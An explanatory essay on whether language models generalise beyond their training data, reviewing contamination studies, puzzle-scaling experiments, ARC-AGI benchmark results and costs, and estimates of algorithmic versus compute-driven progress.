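Suppose a system gets 98 per cent of questions right when its training data cover them and 20 per cent when they don't. If the data cover 95 per cent of the questions on a test, it scores 94 per cent. In a job where the data cover only half the cases, the same system would get 59 per cent right. Nobody could tell from the test score alone whether a system had this weakness or got 94 per cent right on both kinds of question.

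Gary Marcus has made such arguments for many years. In *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions*, he said that "brute force is great" for speech recognition and reading licence plates, but that people understood connected prose much better than machines did. He added that no system was close to summarising an article in a way that a reader could trust. That example has dated, because language models now routinely summarise articles. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM, 2025), he argued that even reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long working before they answer, fail to reason reliably "beyond the distribution", meaning on problems unlike their training data.

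Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, puts more weight on how a model gets its answers. In 2025 she and her colleagues reported that some models matched human accuracy on simple visual puzzles presented as text, but that the rules the models gave for their answers often relied on superficial features. François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, argued in a talk the same year that enlarging models trained on fixed data had made them more skilled but not much better at handling novelty. He thought this had begun to change once models could adapt while working on a problem. Such models can still adapt badly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes one that settled on a false theory of an unfamiliar game and kept acting on it.

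### New numbers and irrelevant clauses

One way to test the argument is to change a familiar question without changing the method needed to solve it. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) did this at Apple in *GSM-Symbolic*, using GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems that need only the four basic operations. They turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. They also wrote harder versions with extra conditions, such as a further discount on a phone bill, and versions with a clause that doesn't affect the answer.

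The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the 25 models tested. Phi-3-mini and Gemma2-9b-it are small models that anyone can download, and o1-preview was OpenAI's first reasoning model.

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
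| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but the small reasoning model o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that such models could not do genuine logical reasoning and were copying steps from their training data.

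The results for new names and numbers are weak evidence for this. GPT-4o lost only a tenth of a point, and the small models' losses may be partly due to chance. A score of 85 per cent on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, and Phi-3-mini fell by only 4.3 points. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published in ICLR Blogposts, objected that Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated the original scores as exact. They acknowledge that the drops are not statistically significant if one accepts this objection.

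Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the open models, using a statistical method that allows some problems to be harder than others, and found a significant change in only eight. They also noticed that the new problems tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges close. Adjusting for the larger numbers removed the effect in about half of the eight models, so some of them may have had trouble with arithmetic rather than with working out what to do. Still, a modest effect in small models from 2023 and 2024 remains plausible, because 100 templates are too few to detect small drops and 21 of the original 25 models scored higher on the familiar problems than they typically did on the new ones.

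The irrelevant clauses caused much larger drops, which chance can't explain. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a repeat of this test in March 2026 with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its problems, so Opus wrote new clauses, and GPT-5.5, a model from another company, checked whether each was irrelevant. Only 117 of 945 passed. In one rejected clause, some of a basketball player's three-point baskets had later been reclassified as two-pointers, which would change the total. With all the clauses included, accuracy fell about as much as in Apple's test. With only the approved ones, it fell by 0 to 2 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

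GPT-4o also did well on the approved clauses, and it was the version that Apple could have tested in 2024. Much of the original drop may therefore have come from ambiguous questions and not from a weakness that newer models have overcome. But ambiguity doesn't explain every mistake. In one of Apple's problems, the task was to work out what Liam should pay now for some school supplies, with a mention that prices had been 10 per cent lower last year. The answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10 per cent and answered $261.90. The 2026 test also has a weakness, because a model decided which clauses were ambiguous and may have rejected some merely because they confuse models. When a second model judged the clauses instead, it kept 36 per cent of them rather than 12, but the drop was still indistinguishable from zero.

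### Had the models seen the questions before?

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested another reason why models might do better on the original problems. GSM8K is on the web, so its questions and answers may have entered the training data, which is called test contamination. The coverage argument is broader, because it also applies to new tests whose questions are very similar to millions in the training data.

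The most direct way to look for contamination is to search the training data for passages from the test. OpenAI checked GPT-3 this way, flagging questions that shared a run of 8 to 13 words with the training text. The method misses paraphrases and translations, and outsiders can't use it when a company keeps its training data secret.

In 2023 Yonatan Oren and colleagues described a way to check, without the training data, whether a model has memorised a test. Many tests list their questions in an arbitrary order, so there is no reason for a model to give the published order a higher probability than any other unless it has memorised the file. The check compares the probability the model gives to the published order with the probabilities it gives to many shuffled ones. It works only if the questions appeared in the training data in their published order and the tester can see the model's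 probabilities.

Researchers can also write a new test and compare models' scores on it with their scores on the original. Hugh Zhang and colleagues did this for GSM8K in 2024 with about 1,000 new problems of similar difficulty. Some model families did noticeably worse on the new problems, but the leading models did about equally well on both sets.

Annual exams provide new questions for testing models, so researchers do not have to write their own. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 exams of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. People scored higher on the 2025 exam, which suggests that it was easier, but the models scored lower. The 2024 questions had been public for longer, so a likely explanation is contamination, meaning that some of them were in the models' training data. The two exams may also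 have differed in ways that matter more to models than to people.

### Puzzles that grow

Shojaee and colleagues, also at Apple, wanted problems that they could make harder without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023.

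Shojaee and colleagues asked reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to write out every move of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and ran each puzzle size 25 times. Claude solved the 5-disk puzzle almost every time, but accuracy collapsed at around 7 or 8 disks and was near zero beyond that. Near that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt hardly helped. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

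A sudden collapse is weaker evidence for this than it looks. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it solves the whole puzzle with probability

p^(2^n − 1).

A model that understood the method perfectly but made an average of one slip in 200 moves (p = 0.995) would solve 86 per cent of 5-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles, 28 per cent of 8-disk puzzles and 0.6 per cent of 10-disk puzzles. Its performance would appear to collapse as the puzzles got larger. Most people would probably slip too if they had to write out the 1,023 moves of the 10-disk puzzle with no chance to correct them.

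Shojaee and colleagues have evidence that the models' mistakes were not just random slips. Claude got through more than 100 moves of the 10-disk puzzle before its first error, but failed before move 50 with 12 disks. A constant error rate would not produce this difference. They also made DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable next token, which removes random slips, and its accuracy still collapsed.

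Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the set-up, arguing that the models were avoiding very long answers. One had stopped partway through a solution with a note that continuing would make the answer too long. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues replied that an 8-disk solution fits easily within the length limit, and that the models' first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255. They also thought a program would reveal little about reasoning, because the training data probably contain many programs for this puzzle.

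*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether long answers caused the failures by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still began to fail at around 8 disks, so the length of the answers did not fully explain the failures.

Lawsen's most damaging criticism was of another puzzle, River Crossing. Pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. The original experiment used up to 20 pairs and a boat that held three people, but the puzzle has no solution with more than five pairs, so the models had been marked wrong for failing to solve impossible puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues later removed these cases, but pointed out that the models mostly failed even with three pairs, which takes 11 moves to solve.

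Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions of River Crossing, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. It struggled far more with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work, so the puzzle's size was a poor guide to its difficulty. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models do worse on River Crossing than on the Tower of Hanoi because the web contains fewer examples of it. They could not check this without the training data, but if they are right, the difference between the two puzzles supports the coverage argument better than the collapse does.

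A later paper, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system asked language models for one move at a time and used repeated answers to catch mistakes. The result shows that models can apply the rules correctly throughout a task this long if something stops their errors from accumulating, though people designed this division of the work and a model might not have been able to plan it alone.

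In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle. They again found that accuracy fell abruptly once a puzzle passed a certain size, often by more than 50 per cent. Doing better on one kind of puzzle did not carry over to others. However, they counted an answer in the wrong format as a failure even if the moves were right. They also assumed that real reasoning would decline gradually and only pattern matching would collapse, but the calculation above contradicts that assumption. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, but their results suggest that the problem persisted beyond the models of early 2025.

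### When researchers control everything a model has seen

Outsiders cannot be sure which problems are new to a commercial model. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this problem by training their own models from scratch on an artificial task. The models had from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters and learned only to transform short strings of letters.

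One of the two main operations replaced each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE became NCCYR. The other moved the first letter to the end, so APPLE became PPLEA. In each problem, the model had to apply two operations in a row and write the intermediate string as well as the answer.

The models were right 100 per cent of the time on combinations of operations that had appeared in training. Zhao and colleagues then left one combination out of the training data: moving the first letter to the end twice. The models had been trained on this operation combined with the other one, but their accuracy on the missing combination was 0.01 per cent. They wrote the correct intermediate step almost every time and then gave the wrong answer.

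The opposite also happened when models that had learned only to replace the letters and then move the first one to the end were asked to do the steps in the other order. They always gave the right answer but the wrong intermediate step. APPLE becomes CCYRN either way, so a model could keep doing what it had practised and still be right. Its written working was therefore no guide to whether it had understood the question.

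This is the clearest demonstration that a model can solve familiar problems perfectly without learning a rule that people would consider obvious. Some of the other tests were less fair. In the hardest, models that had only practised replacing letters had to move them, and a person with the same training could not have guessed the new operation.

Zhao and colleagues support their experiments with a theorem. In simplified form,

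error on new problems ≤ error in training + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks with more training data,

where B is the largest possible error on one problem and Δ measures how much the new problems differ from the training problems, from 0 to 1. This gives a maximum for the error, so it doesn't prove that a model must do badly on unfamiliar problems. Once Δ reaches 0.5, the maximum is at least B, and the theorem says only that the error will be no larger than the largest possible error.

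Adding some of the missing material, about 0.015 per cent of the data, was enough for the models to learn the new combinations quickly. Critics can object that somebody still has to notice the gap and supply the examples. But a model that had learned nothing relevant would have needed far more. It is also uncertain how much the result applies to large language models, which train on millions of different tasks and may have to find more general rules to handle them all. Nobody can run the same test on those models without knowing everything in their training data.

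### The more examples, the better

If models depend on coverage, they should do better on things that appear more often in their training data. Vishaal Udandarao and colleagues tested this in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), using models trained on public collections of 3 million to 400 million picture-caption pairs. For thousands of concepts, such as kinds of bird, aircraft or food, they counted the training pairs that contained the concept and compared that count with how well the models recognised or drew it.

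Each tenfold increase in examples added roughly the same number of percentage points of accuracy, as Banko and Brill had found for choosing between "then" and "than". Suppose a model recognises a rare bird 30 per cent of the time after training on 100 pictures, and each tenfold increase adds 10 points. It would need 10 million pictures of the bird to reach 80 per cent, and that many may not exist.

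The pattern held when Udandarao and colleagues allowed for how closely test pictures resembled training pictures, so near-copies can't explain it. "Zero-shot" in their title usually means doing a task without any examples of it. They argue that the name is misleading when the training data contained thousands of examples of the concept itself. In 2022, Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues had found a similar pattern in language models, which did arithmetic more accurately on numbers that were common in the training text.

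These are correlations, and common concepts may also be easier for other reasons. A model that does better on common concepts may still have learned something general, since people also recognise sparrows more reliably than rare warblers. Outsiders can't repeat the count for the leading models of 2026 because their makers don't release the training data, so it is unknown whether those models learn more from each example.

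### Errors, inefficiency and a ceiling

Critics often move from saying that these systems make mistakes when inputs change to saying that they learn inefficiently, and then that there is a limit to what the whole approach can achieve. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

The experiments clearly support the claim about mistakes. Models from 2024 to 2026 failed on puzzles whose rules they could state, and Zhao's models failed on a combination of steps they had practised separately. But a list of failures goes out of date quickly, and some of the best-known ones came partly from faulty questions. Anyone relying on a model for a particular job needs to test it on unusual cases from that job, because high scores on standard tests and old failures, such as the one on the kiwi question, are not much help.

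There is also good evidence that models learn less efficiently than people, though most of it comes from comparing amounts of training data. By a common estimate, a 13-year-old has heard or read fewer than 100 million words. The language model Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, roughly 10,000 times as much. The comparison is not quite fair, because a child also learns from seeing and acting, while Chinchilla learned about law, medicine and dozens of other subjects that few children know. The inefficiency is also mainly in the initial training, since a trained model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt.

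The case for a limit that more data and compute cannot overcome is much weaker. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained a small model, Phi-3.5, on 10,000 problems with one extra condition. It improved slightly on problems of that kind and got worse on problems with two. They took this to mean that more training data would not improve reasoning. Yet in their results o1-preview solved 94.0 per cent of the problems with two extra conditions, while Phi-3.5 had solved 44.8 per cent without the extra training. This shows that Phi-3.5's limit does not apply to every model. It doesn't show that scale alone was enough, because o1-preview was larger than Phi-3.5 but OpenAI had also trained it to reason.

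The puzzle experiments are weak evidence of a ceiling for the same reason. They measure how accuracy falls as puzzles get larger, but if there were a ceiling, accuracy would stop rising even as developers improved the model. Shojaee and colleagues found that reasoning models could handle larger puzzles than ordinary models before their accuracy collapsed, so at least one change in training had already raised the limit.

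Udandarao's results come closest to showing a real limit, because the world may not contain enough examples of rare things. Developers could not get past that limit just by collecting more data of the same kind, though they could if they found a way to learn more from each example.

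## How do large models do on problems they have not seen?

To find out whether scaling has a limit, researchers need problems whose answers cannot have been in any model's training data. They can use secret puzzles, open questions in mathematics, and jobs from paying clients.

### How an ARC puzzle works

François Chollet's ARC puzzles are the best-known hidden test. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he helped to found, now runs three versions, called ARC-AGI-1, 2 and 3. In the first two, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid and get every square right. In this made-up example, each number stands for a colour:

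```
Example 1            Example 2            Test
2 2 1     2 2 2      3 4 1     1 1 1      4 3 2     ? ? ?
4 2 3  →  2 2 2      1 3 1  →  1 1 1      3 1 3  →  ? ? ?
2 1 4     2 2 2      2 4 1     1 1 1      4 1 3     ? ? ?
```

Filling the grid with its most common colour fits both examples, so the answer is a grid of 3s. Using the colour of the top-left square fits the first example but not the second, where that square is 3 and the output is all 1s. No other fixed position fits both examples. Real ARC puzzles usually have larger grids and less obvious rules, and the rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, so remembering old answers helps little.

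Chollet and his colleagues later reported a weakness in ARC-AGI-1. Entrants in a 2020 contest had together solved about half of its hidden puzzles, mostly by having computers search through combinations of simple grid operations. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, is harder to solve this way. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's contest, states that 2 to 10 members of the public tried each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle and at least two solved it. Two people who tried the hidden puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97 and 98 per cent.

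ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that at each step the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and a list of legal actions. Nobody tells the player what the objects are, what the actions do or how to win. The score compares the number of actions the player takes on each level with the number people needed on their first try, and 100 per cent means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. A program that tried every action until something worked would therefore score badly even if it finished.

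### Scores on the three versions

The table draws mainly on ARC Prize's *Results*. The last column gives scores only for the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models. The two scores from November 2026 come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had earlier given a slightly lower score for Claude Fable 5.2, 79 per cent.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
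|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | May 2025 | – | 3% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | – | 37.6% | – |
| Best model at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | – | – | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | September 2026 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 81.2% |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% |

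ARC-AGI-2 went from nearly impossible to nearly solved in about 14 months. The hidden puzzles were new, but thousands of similar ones already existed. By the end of 2025, ARC Prize had noticed that a model could correctly name the colours that the numbers in a puzzle stood for without being told, a sign that it had trained on ARC material. Training on puzzles in the same format may therefore explain part of the rise.

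ARC-AGI-3 was an unusually clear test of this because its format was new as well as its problems. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Several models still have this gap, including Inkling 2 Small, which the company Thinking Machines released in November 2026. It scored 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Skill at inferring rules from a few grids doesn't by itself make a model good at exploring a game, which is what critics of scaling would have predicted.

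They would have had more trouble predicting how quickly the leading models caught up. Companies could practise on the 25 games ARC Prize had made public, and The Decoder suggested that targeted training might explain some of Opus 5's sudden lead, since it gained less on other tests. But practice on the public games couldn't teach a model the rules of the hidden ones. At the least, the models learned how to approach this kind of game, and eight months after the launch the best scores were far higher than at the start.

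### What the model is allowed to remember

A program called a harness passes the model each screen of a game, sends back the model's chosen action, and controls what the model remembers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. With the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted one also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from earlier moves and condenses the record when it gets too long. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the adapted one. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first model to reach 100 per cent, also with the adapted harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8 per cent with the standard harness and 97.5 per cent with the adapted one.

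OpenAI had already complained about this in July. GPT-5.6 had solved long-standing problems in mathematics, but hardly any of these puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) blamed the standard setup, which discards the model's reasoning after each action. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the official conditions, but GPT-5.6 finished all six levels when it could keep its reasoning. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it left out companies' own settings to keep comparisons fair.

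Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, drew the harshest conclusion from the gap, and it is too harsh. The adapted setup contains no information about any of the games, so it can't have supplied the rules that Astra worked out. People also remember why they made their last move, and keeping a record of one's reasoning helps in almost any long task. A gain from keeping that record therefore differs from the gain from Watson's tool for rhyming clues.

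Other harnesses come closer to Watson, because people worked out a good way to play and built it in. Zeng and colleagues' harness makes a model write the game's rules as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. It reached 99 per cent on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, though Zeng and colleagues used a second model to replay any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system raised Opus 5's score from 30 to 100 per cent. But public games can be a poor guide to hidden ones, as one prizewinner in ARC-AGI-3's contest told ARC Prize. That entrant's best run had all the extra machinery switched off.

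Astra invented some of these tools for itself. Its notes used a compact code for object positions and the order of planned moves. When ARC Prize let it run programs, it wrote a maze solver for one game, then added a program for fighting guards and another that modelled moving patrols. Watson's researchers had to write such tools by hand, and in July Zeng and colleagues were still telling models to write them.

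### What the answers cost

Developers can use brute force after training, too, by having a model make a great many attempts at each problem or reason at great length. If each attempt is right with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each independent attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of being right, a thousand attempts give a 63 per cent chance that at least one is right, and 5,000 give more than 99 per cent. This method works only if there is a way to pick out the right attempt. That is fairly easy with ARC puzzles, because a program that turns every example input into the correct output probably follows the puzzle's rule.

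Ryan Greenblatt used this approach in June 2024, with a language model writing and refining thousands of candidate programs for each puzzle. The method scored 43 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and cost $40,000, according to *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard*. Six months later Jeremy Berman scored 53.6 per cent for $2,900 by generating new programs from the most successful earlier ones. ARC Prize also tested an early version of o3 that month. It scored 75.7 per cent with 6 attempts per puzzle. Using 1,024 attempts and 172 times the computation raised the score to 87.5 per cent, a gain of about 12 points that can fairly be called brute force.

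Brute force explains the later results less well, because prices fell while scores rose. In December 2025, the best score ARC Prize listed on ARC-AGI-2 was 54 per cent, from software that made Google's Gemini 3 Pro revise its answers repeatedly, at $30 a puzzle. The winner of that year's contest for cheap offline systems scored 24 per cent at 20 cents a puzzle. A year later, Yi-Chia Chen won the same contest with 91.25 per cent. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* gives the limit for contest entries as $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each.

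*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another top entry, which scored 87.22 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 using four graphics processors for twelve hours. Several copies of a language model write and test programs separately, and a further stage inspects and revises their answers. Much of the work went into fitting a model with 176 billion parameters onto such modest hardware. Frieder credits many complementary choices rather than any single component, much as IBM's researchers did with Watson. A similar system scored 75.56 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 using one processor for nine hours.

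These entries are cheap partly because they use a model that someone else had already paid to train. The computation still happened, only earlier. But the model was not made for ARC, so the cost of training it is shared with all its other uses.

GPT-6 Astra's costs on ARC-AGI-3 are much higher, but its score doesn't seem to come from extra computation. Users can set how much the model reasons before each move, and ARC Prize tested six settings.

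| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Adapted score | Adapted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

In each setup, the run with the most reasoning cost the least, presumably because a model that thinks before it acts makes fewer moves and spends less time recovering from mistakes. With the adapted setup at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize had expected people to need fewer actions than even a system that eventually solved every game.

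So Astra learned a new game from very little experience of it. That is a sign of intelligence under Chollet's definition, although the definition also takes into account all the experience in Astra's training. Even Astra's cheapest run cost as much as 1,350 human attempts, based on the roughly $12.78 that ARC Prize paid its human players for each game they attempted. The gap in energy is even wider, because a brain uses only about 0.6 cents' worth in a 90-minute session at ordinary electricity prices.

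### Very small models

Some systems do fairly well on ARC-AGI-1 with almost no scale. ARC Prize gave its top paper award for 2025 to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More*, about a network with only 7 million parameters that improves its answer by repeatedly taking it back in as input. The network scored about 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network that nearly matched that score after an hour and a half of training from scratch on one graphics processor. Greenblatt had paid $40,000 for about the same score, though on different puzzles.

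Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program that searches for the shortest set of instructions that reproduces the examples, without using a neural network. It solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural system that had won the 2025 contest with 24 per cent, it reached 31.53 per cent on the contest's leaderboard. As with the Netflix blends, combining the two raised the score because they failed on different puzzles.

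A score of 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 is therefore poor evidence of general intelligence, since a system can reach it without being able to do anything else. Vakde's network trained on the example grids of the puzzles it had to solve, and he notes that the practice puzzles contain every concept the test requires. It scored 7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, but small models are improving on that test too, and one with 76 million parameters reached 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard in 2026. The large models that lead on ARC can also write software and prove theorems, so their scores are stronger evidence of general intelligence.

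ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but not AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike most of what people do. The foundation plans to release a fourth version of the benchmark in early 2027, which will focus on creating new ideas instead of applying known ones.

### A proof that nobody had written

Mathematicians already have a supply of such problems. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeros of a function called zeta, and it limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. If π(x) is the number of primes up to x and Li(x) is a standard estimate of it, the hypothesis is equivalent to

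|π(x) − Li(x)| ≤ C × √x × ln x

for some constant C and every x from 2 upwards. For x equal to a trillion, it means that the estimate is off by no more than about 1.1 million out of 37.6 billion primes.

Alpöge chose and guided the approach for much of the work. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. No person could read that much, but people only have to confirm that the final statement is the Riemann hypothesis and that the checking program is sound. The Lean community certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, ran his own checks and confirmed both the proof and a more general result for a family of related functions.

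Claude can't have remembered this proof, because nobody had found one before, so it is much stronger evidence against pure memorisation than any puzzle score. Claude may well have combined methods from its training data, but mathematicians also build on published methods, and generations of them had not found a combination that worked.

Most of the length that makes the first proof look like brute force was unnecessary. Five days later, a 76,000-line version appeared that was less than a two-hundredth as long, and it also passed Rubinstein's checks.

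It is harder to say how much the proof shows about general ability. A model and an expert who knew which approaches were worth trying produced it together, and nobody has separated their contributions. We also can't calculate a failure rate from a single success. Faisal reports that ARC Prize's organisers think the proof and ARC-AGI-3 require the same abilities: setting goals, planning, remembering and exploring. Yet in July GPT-5.6 could prove theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades, but it failed at simple games, at least when its reasoning was discarded between moves.

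A computer can check whether a mathematical proof is correct, but most jobs have no such automatic check. Automatic checking also made mass attempts work on ARC. It means a model can fail a thousand times, using up only computing time, and developers can train the model on its successes.

### Work that people are paid for

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests models on 240 real freelance projects, such as designing a product, animating a video or building a small game. A model gets the client's instructions and files, and human judges compare its work with what a professional delivered. The score is the share of projects on which the judges rate the model's work at least as good as the professional's.

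The best system in 2025 scored 2.5 per cent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. These scores are better evidence of breadth than ARC scores, because clients had commissioned the projects for their own purposes and the projects have little in common. A sixteenfold rise in 13 months is also hard to reconcile with a ceiling near the 2025 level.

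But GPT-6 Astra, which nearly completed ARC-AGI-3, failed on almost four out of five of these projects. Freelance work evidently takes more than learning the rules of a small closed world. The projects are also simpler than many jobs, since each comes with full instructions and the worker never has to ask the client questions.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. None met that standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

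One organisation's tasks, graded by its own staff, are a small sample. Still, the 17-point gap between two models with nearly equal benchmark results suggests the usual tests miss something that matters in practice. The weaknesses Epoch found in research tasks also suggest this. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

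They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This makes it much harder to improve such work with more computation. A model could write a thousand versions of a report, one of which might be excellent, but if it can't recognise the best version, it has no reliable way to choose it.

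## How much progress comes from compute, and how much from better methods?

The best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3 to almost 96 per cent in 18 months, but a score doesn't show whether developers used more computation or made better use of it. Researchers were trying to separate these two causes of progress long before large language models.

### Estimates from the time of the two prizes

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Katja Grace, 2013) compared gains from better software with gains from better hardware in areas including chess, Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulation and machine learning. Grace concluded that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100 per cent as much as better hardware. In chess, each seemed to account for about half of the improvement, although the data were very noisy. People had picked some of the physics examples because the software had improved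 a lot, which would exaggerate its role.

Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso later studied chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), they attributed 49 to 94 per cent of the improvement to computing power, depending on the field. They also found that steady progress needed exponential growth in computing power, much as Banko and Brill had found with training text.

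Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that by 2019 developers could match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, with one forty-fourth of the training compute. If chips double in performance every two years, they improve about elevenfold in that time, so methods had improved faster than hardware. Hernandez and Brown thought that even 44 might be far too low, because it counts only progress made after a network first reached that accuracy. The methods of 2000 might have needed an astronomical amount of compute to match AlexNet.

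### Effective compute

Researchers now usually express better methods as savings in compute. If a new method needs 1 unit of compute to reach a result for which the old method needed 5, its algorithmic efficiency is 5 times as high. *Effective compute* combines this with the amount actually used:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

It is the amount of compute that a developer using the old method would have needed to get the same result.

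Dividing up the credit for a product is awkward. Suppose compute and efficiency both grow tenfold, so that effective compute goes from 1 to 100. If compute grows first, it adds 9 units and efficiency adds the other 90. If efficiency grows first, the figures are the other way round. Logarithms remove the problem by turning the product into a sum:

log(growth in effective compute) = log(growth in compute) + log(growth in efficiency)

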